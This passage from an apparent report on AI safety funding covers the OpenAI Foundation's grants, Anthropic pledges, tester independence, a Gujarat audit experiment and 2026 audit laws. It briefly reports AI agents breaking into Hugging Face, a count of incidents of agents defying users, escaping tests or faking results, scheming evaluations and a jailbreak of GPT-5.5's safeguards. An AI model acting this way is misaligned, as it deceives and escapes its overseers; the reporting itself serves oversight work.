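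The stake has probably grown in value since. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, then another $11 billion in November at $1.25 trillion. If the new shares issued in March reduced the Foundation's percentage as they did other shareholders', its stake fell from 26 percent to about 22 percent, which would have been worth around $280 billion in November.

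Those prices come from private sales of small stakes in OpenAI. The company had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, a Russian report that cites the Wall Street Journal. If the Foundation tried to sell its whole stake at once, it would get far less than $280 billion.

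#### What it has promised and what it has paid

The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and what it calls AI resilience, but has not said when it will spend the money. In March 2026, its chair set a target of spending at least $1 billion over the following year, which also covers jobs and community programmes (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*).

This was a big increase. The nonprofit gave about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley for research on controlling very advanced AI. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, nearly all of it to community groups.

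By late September 2026 the Foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815 million and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund summarises. By early December it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid several hundred million, according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a report by the Chinese business news outlet TMTPost. TMTPost attributes these figures to a tax filing, but the filing covers 2025, so they probably came from the Foundation itself. If the figures are right, the Foundation met its target early, because it counts grants when it approves them.

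| Programme | Amount | What the Foundation has published |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's research, April 2026 | About $100 million | A programme announcement |
| AI resilience, June 2026 | More than $130 million "to finalize" | No list of grants by 1 November |
| Public health data, September 2026 | More than $125 million | Examples of the projects |
| Community groups, October 2026 | $50 million | All 163 recipients |

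#### How much of it is AI safety

The AI resilience programme is the only one in the table that could pay for much safety work, and its $130 million is 13 percent of the $1 billion approved by December. The programme may have grown since June, but it covers much more than AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs it, lists four areas in *Resilience in the age of AI*: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

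Some of the biological work, such as cleaning indoor air, would protect people from ordinary flu as well as from a pathogen designed with a chatbot's help. Model safety, which includes independent testing and alignment research, is the area closest to what AI developers neglect. If the four areas received equal amounts, model safety would get about $33 million, roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. Nobody outside the Foundation can check the actual split without a list of grants.

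Critics think all of this is too slow. *$1 billion is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a charity that expects superhuman AI soon should plan to spend all its money quickly. It also objects that the $25 billion came without a plan to sell shares. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend that amount.

US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. That rule doesn't apply to public charities, but for comparison, 5 percent of $280 billion would be $14 billion a year.

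The Foundation has a reasonable excuse because its shares aren't yet traded on a stock market and it had almost no staff a year ago. Manifund counts three named people on the AI resilience team and says the Foundation was still advertising in November for someone to run grants on model safety. Keeping control of OpenAI is a weaker excuse for holding on to the shares. Only the Foundation has the special voting rights used to appoint OpenAI's directors, so it should keep control even if it sold 2 percent of the company, which would raise $25 billion at November's price.

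### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic has no equivalent foundation, so its shareholders will decide individually how much to give. Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. He added that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that Anthropic had promised to match their gifts.

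Those pledges don't commit any money to AI safety. A co-founder could keep the promise by donating mosquito nets, and many of Anthropic's staff come from a community of donors who care about global health as well as AI. The company's own philanthropy has also gone towards global health. Observer reports that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have committed $200 million to programmes that use Claude to screen vaccine candidates and help health workers and farmers.

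Outsiders may not be able to trace donations from AI companies' shareholders. Rich donors often give to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that holds the gift until the donor recommends where to send it. The donor gets the tax deduction at once, but the money may sit there for years. The family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported $126 million in grants in 2024, including about $82 million to one such fund, whose public filings don't show where the Huangs' money ends up. If Anthropic's staff give this way, their gifts will count as charity long before any laboratory can use the money to hire.

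Most of the pledged shares will be hard to spend until Anthropic lists on a stock market, and staff usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell. The company was still preparing to list on 11 November, according to Sostav. Inshe TV's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays Bloomberg, says that possible investors were by then discussing a valuation of $1.2 to $1.3 trillion, down from the $1.5 trillion predicted earlier. OpenAI delayed its own listing, which is expected in 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

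### From shares to safety grants

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies go public, Stan reports. Berger compares that to four or five Gates Foundations, but his figure covers giving to all causes, not just AI safety.

PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, published a model that tries to work out how much would reach AI safety. It starts with three pots of wealth, which add up to $310.7 billion:

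- the OpenAI Foundation's stake, at $221.5 billion;
- the wealth of Anthropic's founders, at $78.3 billion;
- the wealth of Anthropic's employees, at $10.9 billion.

It then estimates how many of the shares the owners can sell, how much they give away each year, and what part of that goes to AI safety.

In the main scenario, from 2028 the Foundation provides about $3.17 billion a year for AI safety and Anthropic's founders provide $3.68 billion. The total, calculated before rounding, is $6.84 billion a year, up from $0.41 billion in 2027. Each year the Foundation gives 1.4 percent of its pot to safety, and the founders give 4.7 percent of theirs.

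A hypothetical example shows how demanding those rates are. If the Foundation could sell half of its shares and gave away a tenth of the proceeds each year, it would make $11.1 billion in annual grants, and 29 percent of that would have to go to AI safety to reach $3.17 billion. The whole AI resilience programme, only part of which is for AI safety, received about 13 percent of the grants approved by December 2026. If all 13 percent counted, the Foundation would provide $1.4 billion a year.

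With the same first two percentages, the founders would give away $3.9 billion a year, and 94 percent of it would have to go to AI safety. The model therefore depends on them selling faster, giving faster, or caring much more about safety than the Foundation does. That is a lot to assume about people who have named no causes in their pledge, though it isn't absurd, since several of them left OpenAI partly over safety concerns.

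The next table changes one assumption at a time. The rows on founders' ownership and the size of the employees' pot come from PierreChuzeville's tests, and the others come from simple arithmetic on the model's figures.

| Change | AI safety funding per year from 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (main scenario) | $6.8 billion |
| Founders own one percentage point more, or less, of Anthropic | $7.2 billion, or $6.5 billion |
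| Anthropic's employees own $60 billion, not $10.9 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Employees own $60 billion and give to safety at the founders' rate | $9.7 billion |
| New shares issued in March diluted the Foundation's stake | $6.4 billion |
| The Foundation gives safety half the share that the model assumes | $5.3 billion |
| Both companies are worth a fifth less | $5.5 billion |
| The Foundation starts selling a year late | $3.7 billion in 2028 |

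Raising the wealth in the employees' row to $60 billion brings the total close to the $370 billion that another forecaster, Nan Ransohoff, estimated. It does not change the model's safety funding figure, because the model counts only the Foundation and the founders as sources of safety grants. Close agreement between two forecasts of total wealth therefore does not show how much safety research these people will fund.

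The row on dilution corrects an apparent mistake in the model, which values the Foundation's stake at $221.5 billion, or 26 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion value after its March round. The Foundation held 26 percent before that round, in which investors bought $122 billion of new shares. The correction is small, and the higher valuation in November more than offsets it.

The starting point also seems too low. PierreChuzeville puts safety funding at $0.22 billion in 2025, but Coefficient alone reported committing $351 million that year, and the largest funders' plans for 2026 add up to about $1.55 billion. Some of the gap comes from the model's strict definition of AI safety. Compared with those plans, $6.8 billion would be a four- to fivefold rise, which is still large but much smaller than the sixteenfold rise in the model.

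PierreChuzeville calls the model a scenario and invites criticism of it. The model's most believable result is that the money arrives suddenly or not at all, because both large sources depend on stock market listings in the same industry at about the same time. If one listing goes badly, the other probably will too.

### Money straight from companies

AI companies also pay for outside safety research without waiting for anyone to get rich. The amounts in cash are small.

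The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Anthropic spent that much on computing roughly every five hours in the first half of 2026. According to Manifund, the fund gave out most of its money in 2024 and 2025, has announced no grants since December 2025, and seems to be winding down. The fund plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

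The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund at first, so the companies were less directly involved in choosing grantees. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund itself since then.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, promised in October 2026 to give British research on the safety and security of AI agents computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years. That is $50 million a year, more than the whole pool of Britain's Alignment Project. The computing power will help researchers who have had to study small models because they couldn't afford to run large ones. But it won't pay their salaries, and it will probably cost Nvidia much less than $250 million. Some of the Huangs' personal gifts work in a similar way. By mid-May they had bought $108.3 million of computing for universities and nonprofits from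 CoreWeave, a cloud company in which Nvidia is a major investor.

Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI developers, announced a $5 million fund in September 2026. The fund covers subjects such as misalignment, interpretability and AI agents that escape their sandboxes, and can pay for researchers' time or that of Mercor's own experts. Small companies can apply unless they sell AI training data, which rules out Mercor's competitors. Google DeepMind joined several funders, including Schmidt Sciences, in a call for research on the safety of groups of AI agents, worth up to $10 million in total. The call closed in August.

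### Whether the source of the money matters

Many nonprofits worry about the OpenAI Foundation's independence, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The Foundation shares most of its directors with OpenAI and would lose about $28 billion if OpenAI's share price fell by 10 percent. That loss would be more than 200 times what the Foundation had set aside for AI resilience in June. If it funded a laboratory whose tests persuaded a regulator to block OpenAI's next model, the grant would have achieved its purpose but cost the Foundation billions of dollars in lost share value.

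The OpenAI Foundation could influence research without anyone giving an order. AI safety groups cannot apply to it for money and must wait for an invitation, so the staff of a group that wants a grant might reasonably decide to delay a report attacking OpenAI until next year. Jobs raise the same worry, because the field is small and someone who criticises OpenAI now may later apply to work at the Foundation. Its head of life sciences came from Coefficient, and the former head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme joined it in July 2026.

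#### Evidence from medicine and tobacco

Other industries provide good evidence that funding sources can affect research results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of drug and medical device research by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, found that studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable results 27 percent more often than other studies and reached favourable conclusions 34 percent more often. The usual quality checks didn't explain the gap. Companies can influence results in ways those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative or not publishing a disappointing trial.

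Tobacco research is a more extreme case. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. This doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's mind, because tobacco companies could also have chosen researchers who already agreed with them, but the effect on someone relying on the research is much the same.

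Both comparisons fit some AI safety work better than others. A developer that pays for a test of its own model is in almost the same position as a drug company paying for a trial. A foundation that pays a university to study how neural networks represent facts has much less to gain or lose from the answer. Its money is more likely to influence which questions researchers ask than what they conclude. Strauss and colleagues found that AI companies published slightly less than universities did about high-stakes uses of the companies' products, which fits that worry. No study of AI safety seems to have compared conclusions by funder, as Barnes and Bero did. Such a study would be cheap and useful, and its funder should preferably hold no shares in an AI company.

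#### The case for taking the money

Few donors without links to AI offer money for safety work. Cari Tuna, a donor to Coefficient, told Stanford that companies have strong reasons to make AI powerful but no comparable incentives to make sure it is used safely. A laboratory that turned down every donor with a link to AI would turn down Coefficient, Tallinn and probably Schmidt, and would have to rely on government grants.

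An independent body can also choose the projects, as Britain's AI Security Institute does for the Alignment Project. Anthropic's contribution didn't stop the institute from reporting the August 2026 incident involving Claude. That is only one case, and taxpayers cover most of the institute's budget, so losing a company's money would hurt it less than it would hurt a small nonprofit.

One defence of funding safety work with AI shares is that the shares tend to be worth more when the work needs more money. They will be worth far more if AI becomes extremely powerful, which is when safety researchers will need far more funding, and they will fall if AI progress stalls, when there is less danger to prevent. An investor might even buy AI shares for this reason.

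Paying for safety work with AI company shares succeeds only if share prices rise and fall with the danger, and they often won't. Prices fell in the autumn of 2026 because investors worried about overspending on data centres, although the models were as capable as before. A serious accident could be worse, since it might destroy the shares' value just as everyone decides safety needs more money. Stan describes independent scrutiny of AI as becoming a "derivative" of the companies' valuations, which ought to worry people most after such an accident.

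### Rules that funders have adopted

Coefficient's policy of passing its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation is the clearest attempt to deal with part of the problem. The policy also covers Good Ventures' shares, but not any that the two foundations' donors own themselves. It applies "by default", which allows exceptions.

Astralis, which funds safety work in Europe and Asia, is stricter about where its money comes from. It accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy. It has more than a dozen donors, and none dominates. Even so, by August 2026 it had mobilised about as much that year as the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round.

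Refusing this money may become a much bigger sacrifice. In PierreChuzeville's model, all of the new money comes from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, so a funder that refused both would get none of it. As Manifund describes it, the rule also seems to let in an early investor who never worked at an AI company, although that person may have more money at stake than most of the employees it excludes.

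Donors could reduce the conflict in two ways. A founder could give shares early to an independent foundation that sells them on a fixed schedule, so that after a few years its budget no longer depends on the company's share price. Donors could also pay several years' grants in advance, so that a laboratory doesn't need to please anyone to keep the money.

The OpenAI Foundation has done a little of this. Its community grants let recipients choose any AI product, or none, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). In September it also added Paul Christiano to its board. He helped develop learning from human feedback at OpenAI, then left and founded the Alignment Research Center. But the simplest and most useful step for AI safety would be to publish the resilience grants and say who chose them, so that people could see whether any of the money goes to OpenAI's critics.

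## Who pays for independent testing and audits

Donors can pay the salaries of outside testers, but the testers also need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, see its training data or talk to the people who built it. A developer therefore has some power over its testers even if it pays them nothing, unless the law requires it to give them access.

### Four ways to pay a tester

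In client-pays auditing, a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Most financial audits and some AI testing work this way. Other AI testers rely on donations or public money. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor.

| Who pays | Who picks the tester | Who sets the scope | Who controls access and publication | What a tester risks by reporting bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
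| Donors (METR) | The developer, by agreeing to let it in | The two negotiate | The developer grants access and can usually remove secrets | Future access, but not income |
| Government (UK AI Security Institute) | The government | The institute, within the access it gets | The developer grants access, and publication depends on their agreement | Future access, but not its budget |
| Developer, by contract (Irregular) | The developer | The contract | The contract | The next contract |
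| Developer, by legal duty (Illinois) | The developer | The law | The law guarantees access, and the developer can remove secrets before publishing | Next year's audit |

METR publishes the clearest funding policy of these testers. METR says it has not accepted money from AI companies, though it makes use of "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and the UK AI Security Institute is among its funders. It also refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction, according to METR's *Why donate?*

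That rule covers employees but not investors. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants to it. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for most of the grants the fund organises, invested early in Anthropic. He doesn't work there, and METR has many other supporters, so this tie is much weaker than a fee from Anthropic would be.

Refusing fees makes it harder for METR to hire. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says METR has to judge increasingly complex arguments about why a model is safe, so it needs people who might otherwise work at a frontier developer. It has to use donations to compete for them on pay.

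#### Government testers

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), so developers can't cut its budget. But AISI depends on developers to let it test their models before release, and it can't stop a release. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer (2026), reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" that got around the safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. AISI couldn't run proper tests on the final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

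The fix may have worked, but the institute couldn't tell the public whether it did, despite having money, expertise and no reason to please OpenAI.

#### Testers that sell their services

Irregular is a commercial security company that tests models' hacking abilities for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its investors expect a return, and it has so few possible clients that it can't easily afford to lose one.

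Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, has moved from donations towards selling its work. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a grant of $2,178,700 made when Apollo was a nonprofit project. Apollo says it ran evaluations for all the major AI developers in 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, citing "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026).

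Few organisations other than AI developers and governments would buy a test of a frontier model, so demand for Apollo's tests probably brings it more income from the companies it tests. Apollo also has a separate team building products for monitoring AI agents. The separation should mean that the people who write evaluations don't have to sell software to the same client, but the company as a whole still gains from keeping its clients happy.

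### The outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in outside organizations on different terms. It engaged CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to validate its main findings and suggest improvements, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. CrowdStrike was presumably paid for this advice. METR and Redwood Research carried out a separate investigation and published it themselves.

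Two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, working as a METR contractor, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's donors paid for the work. OpenAI paid no fee but gave the investigators free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

METR's team had unusually good access. They read the agents' message board and had about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI had planned for a two-day visit, but it invited the team back after METR's first private report questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and again after the second report pointed out gaps. In this case criticism brought METR more access, at least while the criticism was private.

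OpenAI still controlled a lot:

- It chose the dates the team could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's repairs were all out of scope.
- It could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.
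- It limited the published report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100.

A tester that earns nothing from a company can still have a reason to be gentle with it. METR admits in a footnote that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators stand by their conclusions.

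METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

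The best evidence on whether auditors report differently when the companies they audit can't choose or pay them comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there that could cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator.

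Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

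Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. They worked with the regulator and studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
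2. They paid the auditors from a central pool of money raised for the study. The flat fee of about $900 covered the cost of the tests and left a small profit.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, the researchers paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average was still $900.

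Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants in the old system, which showed how inaccurate the auditors' reports on those plants were. The table gives approximate shares, calculated from the study's results for all pollutants combined.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Random auditor, paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
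| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The old reports had been least accurate for particles in chimney smoke, where auditors hired by the plants reported 7 percent of readings over the limit and back-checks found 59 percent. The auditors put 73 percent of readings just below the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

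Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm tended to report more pollution at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it, so the difference didn't come from more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

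Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. They argue that each change depends on the others. Without checks, a plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor. Without random assignment, plants could choose lenient auditors, so auditors would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency even if their work was checked. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the tests might skip them.

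#### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the same when a developer picks its own tester, and the central pool would be easy to copy. Developers could pay 0.1 percent of their computing bills into a fund, and someone else would choose and pay the testers. Anthropic's share for the first half of 2026 would have been about $9 million, more than 20 times the value of the free model use in METR's Hugging Face investigation.

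Random assignment would do less for AI testing than it did for audits in Gujarat. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, but only a handful of organisations can investigate a frontier model, and they specialise in different dangers. A random draw might send a team that studies pathogens to look for deceptive agents. A public body could instead match testers to developers by expertise, and developers still couldn't choose their own testers.

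Back-checks would work for some AI tests. A second team could rerun one in five tests of whether a model helps people make weapons, using the same version of the model, and compare the scores. That would catch invented results, but not a scope that left out the worst danger. The latter seems the more likely failure in AI, where the developer often helps set the scope.

The Gujarat auditors also had a legal limit to measure against, in milligrams per cubic metre, while AI evaluators have no standard as clear. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much from a test about how a model will behave outside the test's settings. An honest evaluator could therefore score every test correctly and still misjudge how dangerous the model is.

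The fall in pollution depended on the regulator's power to punish. More accurate AI audits might change little if a developer could publish unfavorable results without changing anything, as OpenAI was free to do after AISI broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards.

### The rules and pledges of 2026

Several new laws and promises would increase outside testing, but none of them takes the choice of tester away from the developer.

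| Rule or pledge | Who pays | Who chooses | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, among competent auditors without financial ties to it | Signed in July 2026, with audits from 2028 |
| California's auditor laws | The developer, if the original proposals are a guide | The developer, from auditors the state has checked | Signed by October 2026, and still to be put into practice |
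| White House Accord | Probably the company | The company | Signed in September 2026, with first agreements in November |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR uses its own money | Anthropic | Yes, since October 2026 |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | METR takes no fee, and the terms for the others are unclear | OpenAI | Agreements signed in November 2026 |

#### Illinois and California

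Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, an AI safety law with an audit requirement, on 6 July 2026. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement in its own AI safety law, the RAISE Act, but the requirement was dropped during months of negotiation in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois's yearly audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit covers whether the developer has obeyed the law and whether its internal controls work. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they follow it. A developer that promised to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and then ran a poor test, might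 still pass.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires independent audits of developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train the very largest models. The developer pays the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the findings. The developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

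Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with its trade secrets and security details removed. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency would also get a redacted version. So the public should learn whether the auditor found serious problems, but may not see the evidence.

These rules address the most direct kind of influence, a client paying more for a good report, but they leave the developer free to hire someone else the next year. An auditor therefore still has a reason to be known as easy to work with. Gujarat's rules had the same gap. Illinois might do better because its reports will be public and the big developers attract a lot of scrutiny, but the state won't repeat any of the auditor's checks.

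California has focused on who may call themselves an AI auditor. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that by October 2026 the state had signed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. The state's two bills on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405, date from 2025. As first written, SB 813 let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, while AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with the state and gave the public a way to report misconduct. Either approach could keep out incompetent auditors, but a developer would still choose and pay the auditor it preferred.

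#### The White House Accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It is a single page, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop them from breaking into computer systems.
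2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' brief promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, which would give them a large part in deciding how they are tested. Crowell & Moring point out that these meetings could also raise competition-law problems.

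Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the companies never defined who is qualified to audit them, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then approve them, or agree to such a narrow scope that its favourable report meant very little. Desai wants minimum qualifications and disclosure of commercial ties, which would probably bring her firm more business, but the gap she describes is real.

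#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work alongside the staff for months and can follow a model through training. Apollo Research argues that this is necessary because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to be its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. If Faculty found a fault serious enough to delay a model, Accenture's business with Anthropic could suffer. Tom's Guide also reports on an open letter in which several evaluators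 said that nobody embedded in a developer should do other substantial business with it. Accenture's existing business with Anthropic made it a poor first choice by that standard.

The terms for METR are much better. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can't block publication and can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

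Outside evaluators of Claude models fall into three levels, and METR is the only one at the top. Those on the middle level see less but can publish without approval. Those on the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. So evaluators described as "independent" could have very different amounts of freedom.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for removals simply because a finding makes the company look bad. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information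 or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of testers but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its weaker commitments under the White House Accord. Apollo initially gets "selected" models and training data, so OpenAI still decides what Apollo sees. This differs from METR's position at Anthropic, although OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase and may widen access later.

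Evaluators need a company's staff to be able to talk freely as much as they need its documents. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, engineers who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to tell an embedded evaluator about a problem.

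The teams are also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. They could still do useful work by choosing one or two questions, as Apollo has done at OpenAI, but the public shouldn't take their silence on other questions as reassurance.

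Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges national banks fees and decides which examiners to send them, so a bank pays for its own supervision but can't choose or dismiss its examiners. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and no law would stop the company from ending the invitation.

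## How much safety spending would be enough

When American agencies consider a new safety rule, they typically value each life it would save at about $10 million and compare the total with the cost. Economists who apply this method to AI conclude that the world should spend far more on safety. Their least reliable estimate is how much each dollar reduces the danger, because nobody has measured it.

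### Jones's calculation

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone in the next 20 years. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding that chance is worth $100,000 to each person, or $5,000 a year. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts this at about 5 percent of American GDP.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly in lost economic activity, when the disease threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people. He argues only that people accepted a large cost to avoid a smaller risk than the one many experts see in AI, and doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

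The simple sum gives the value of removing the whole risk, but spending might remove only some of it. Jones therefore builds a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption, c, and safety, x, for ten years. At the end of that time there is a single chance, δ(x), that AI kills everyone. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, V is the value of the rest of the person's life if AI doesn't end it, and β discounts that value because it comes later. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it adds in expected life. Jones writes that condition as

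s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

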